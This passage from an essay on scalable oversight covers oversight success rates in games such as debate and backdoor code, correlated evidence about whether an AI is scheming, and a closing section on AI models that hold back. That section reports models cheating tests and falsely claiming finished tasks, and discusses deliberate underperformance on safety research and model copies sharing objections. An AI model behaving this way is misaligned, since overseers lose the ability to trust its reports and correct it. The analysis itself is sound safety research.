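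| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

For comparison, a chess player rated 400 points below her opponent can expect to score about 9%. The chances fell further for stronger models.

Adding links to a chain narrows the gap at each one, but every link has to hold. If each of five links independently held 90% of the time, the whole chain would hold about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The same calculation applies to Leike's levels, unless people can catch a failure at one level before they train the next assistant.

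All the players were language models, so the figures don't show where a human overseer would fall on the scale. They are evidence against the idea that nothing special happens as the gap widens. They also show that the task matters a great deal, since at the same gap in general ability the overseer had about a one in two chance of success in debate and less than one in ten in the war game. A layperson's success in judging debates about stories is therefore weak evidence about whether she could find a backdoor.

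### When the experts disagree

So far, the pharmacist has only lacked someone more knowledgeable to consult. For some questions, no such person has ever existed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't define a bus precisely. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, so a panel of the best physicists would have confidently given the wrong answer.

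The paper is mainly about whether a new AI is safe to release. Deciding this requires judging, for example, how far results from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model apply to the new one. Debate and similar methods divide a hard question into smaller ones, assuming that a person can answer each clearly and correctly. Here, experts disagree about some of the smaller questions. Dividing the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but the paper leaves open whether they are.

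Another difficulty arises when someone has to combine the answers. The paper imagines ten studies that all suggest the next AI isn't scheming but share an assumption that nobody has noticed. Suppose each study would be twice as likely to reach this conclusion if the AI were safe. If the studies are independent, together they favour safety by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that in this case the studies would reach the same conclusion whether or not the AI was safe. The combined weight is then only

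1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,024) = 9.9.

Someone who began with even odds should still think there is about a 9% chance that the AI is scheming, not 0.1%. More studies of the same kind could never raise the weight above 10. They are like the followers of Goldman's guru, whose agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word, although each study may be sound.

Physicists eventually abandoned the aether because experiments contradicted it, but people can't safely test a dangerous AI by releasing it. Experts on AI safety may also share a bias. Irving remarks that people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work, and he expects such systematic errors to be a big issue when AI systems do safety research.

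*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* proposes two ways to test oversight on such tasks. The first is sandwiching, which uses questions that are easy for experts to supervise but hard for laypeople. This can show how much a method helps laypeople, but it still depends on experts who can supervise the task. The second uses research projects that finished after a model's training data ended. This is closer to the problem of overseeing superhuman AI, because the judges can include the best experts in the field and later results can show whether they were wrong, though it works only for disputes that have since been settled.

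### An expert who holds back

The patient assumes that her doctor is trying to help, and most of the experiments assume that the source does its best at whatever role it has, but an AI may not. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* reports that when a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of cases. The researchers could easily catch these false claims because they knew the tasks were impossible.

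Poor work is harder to recognise than a false claim of success. A model that objected to a piece of safety research might do it less well than it could instead of refusing openly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* lists deliberate sabotage as one way that automating alignment research could fail, but focuses instead on unintended errors.

In judge hacking, a model tries to win approval it hasn't earned. A model that holds back may instead submit work that looks as mediocre as it is, and an overseer who can't do the task himself will probably conclude that the task was difficult. Hardwig allowed a layman to distrust an expert with the wrong motives, but the layman first needs some sign of those motives. A second copy of the same model might not provide that sign, because it could share the first copy's objections and hold back too.

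Developers could look for this by comparing a model's grades on two versions of the same task, only one of which is described as safety research. But this test works only on tasks they can grade. When only the AI can judge how well a task could be done, developers would need another way to tell whether it is unwilling or unable to do better.
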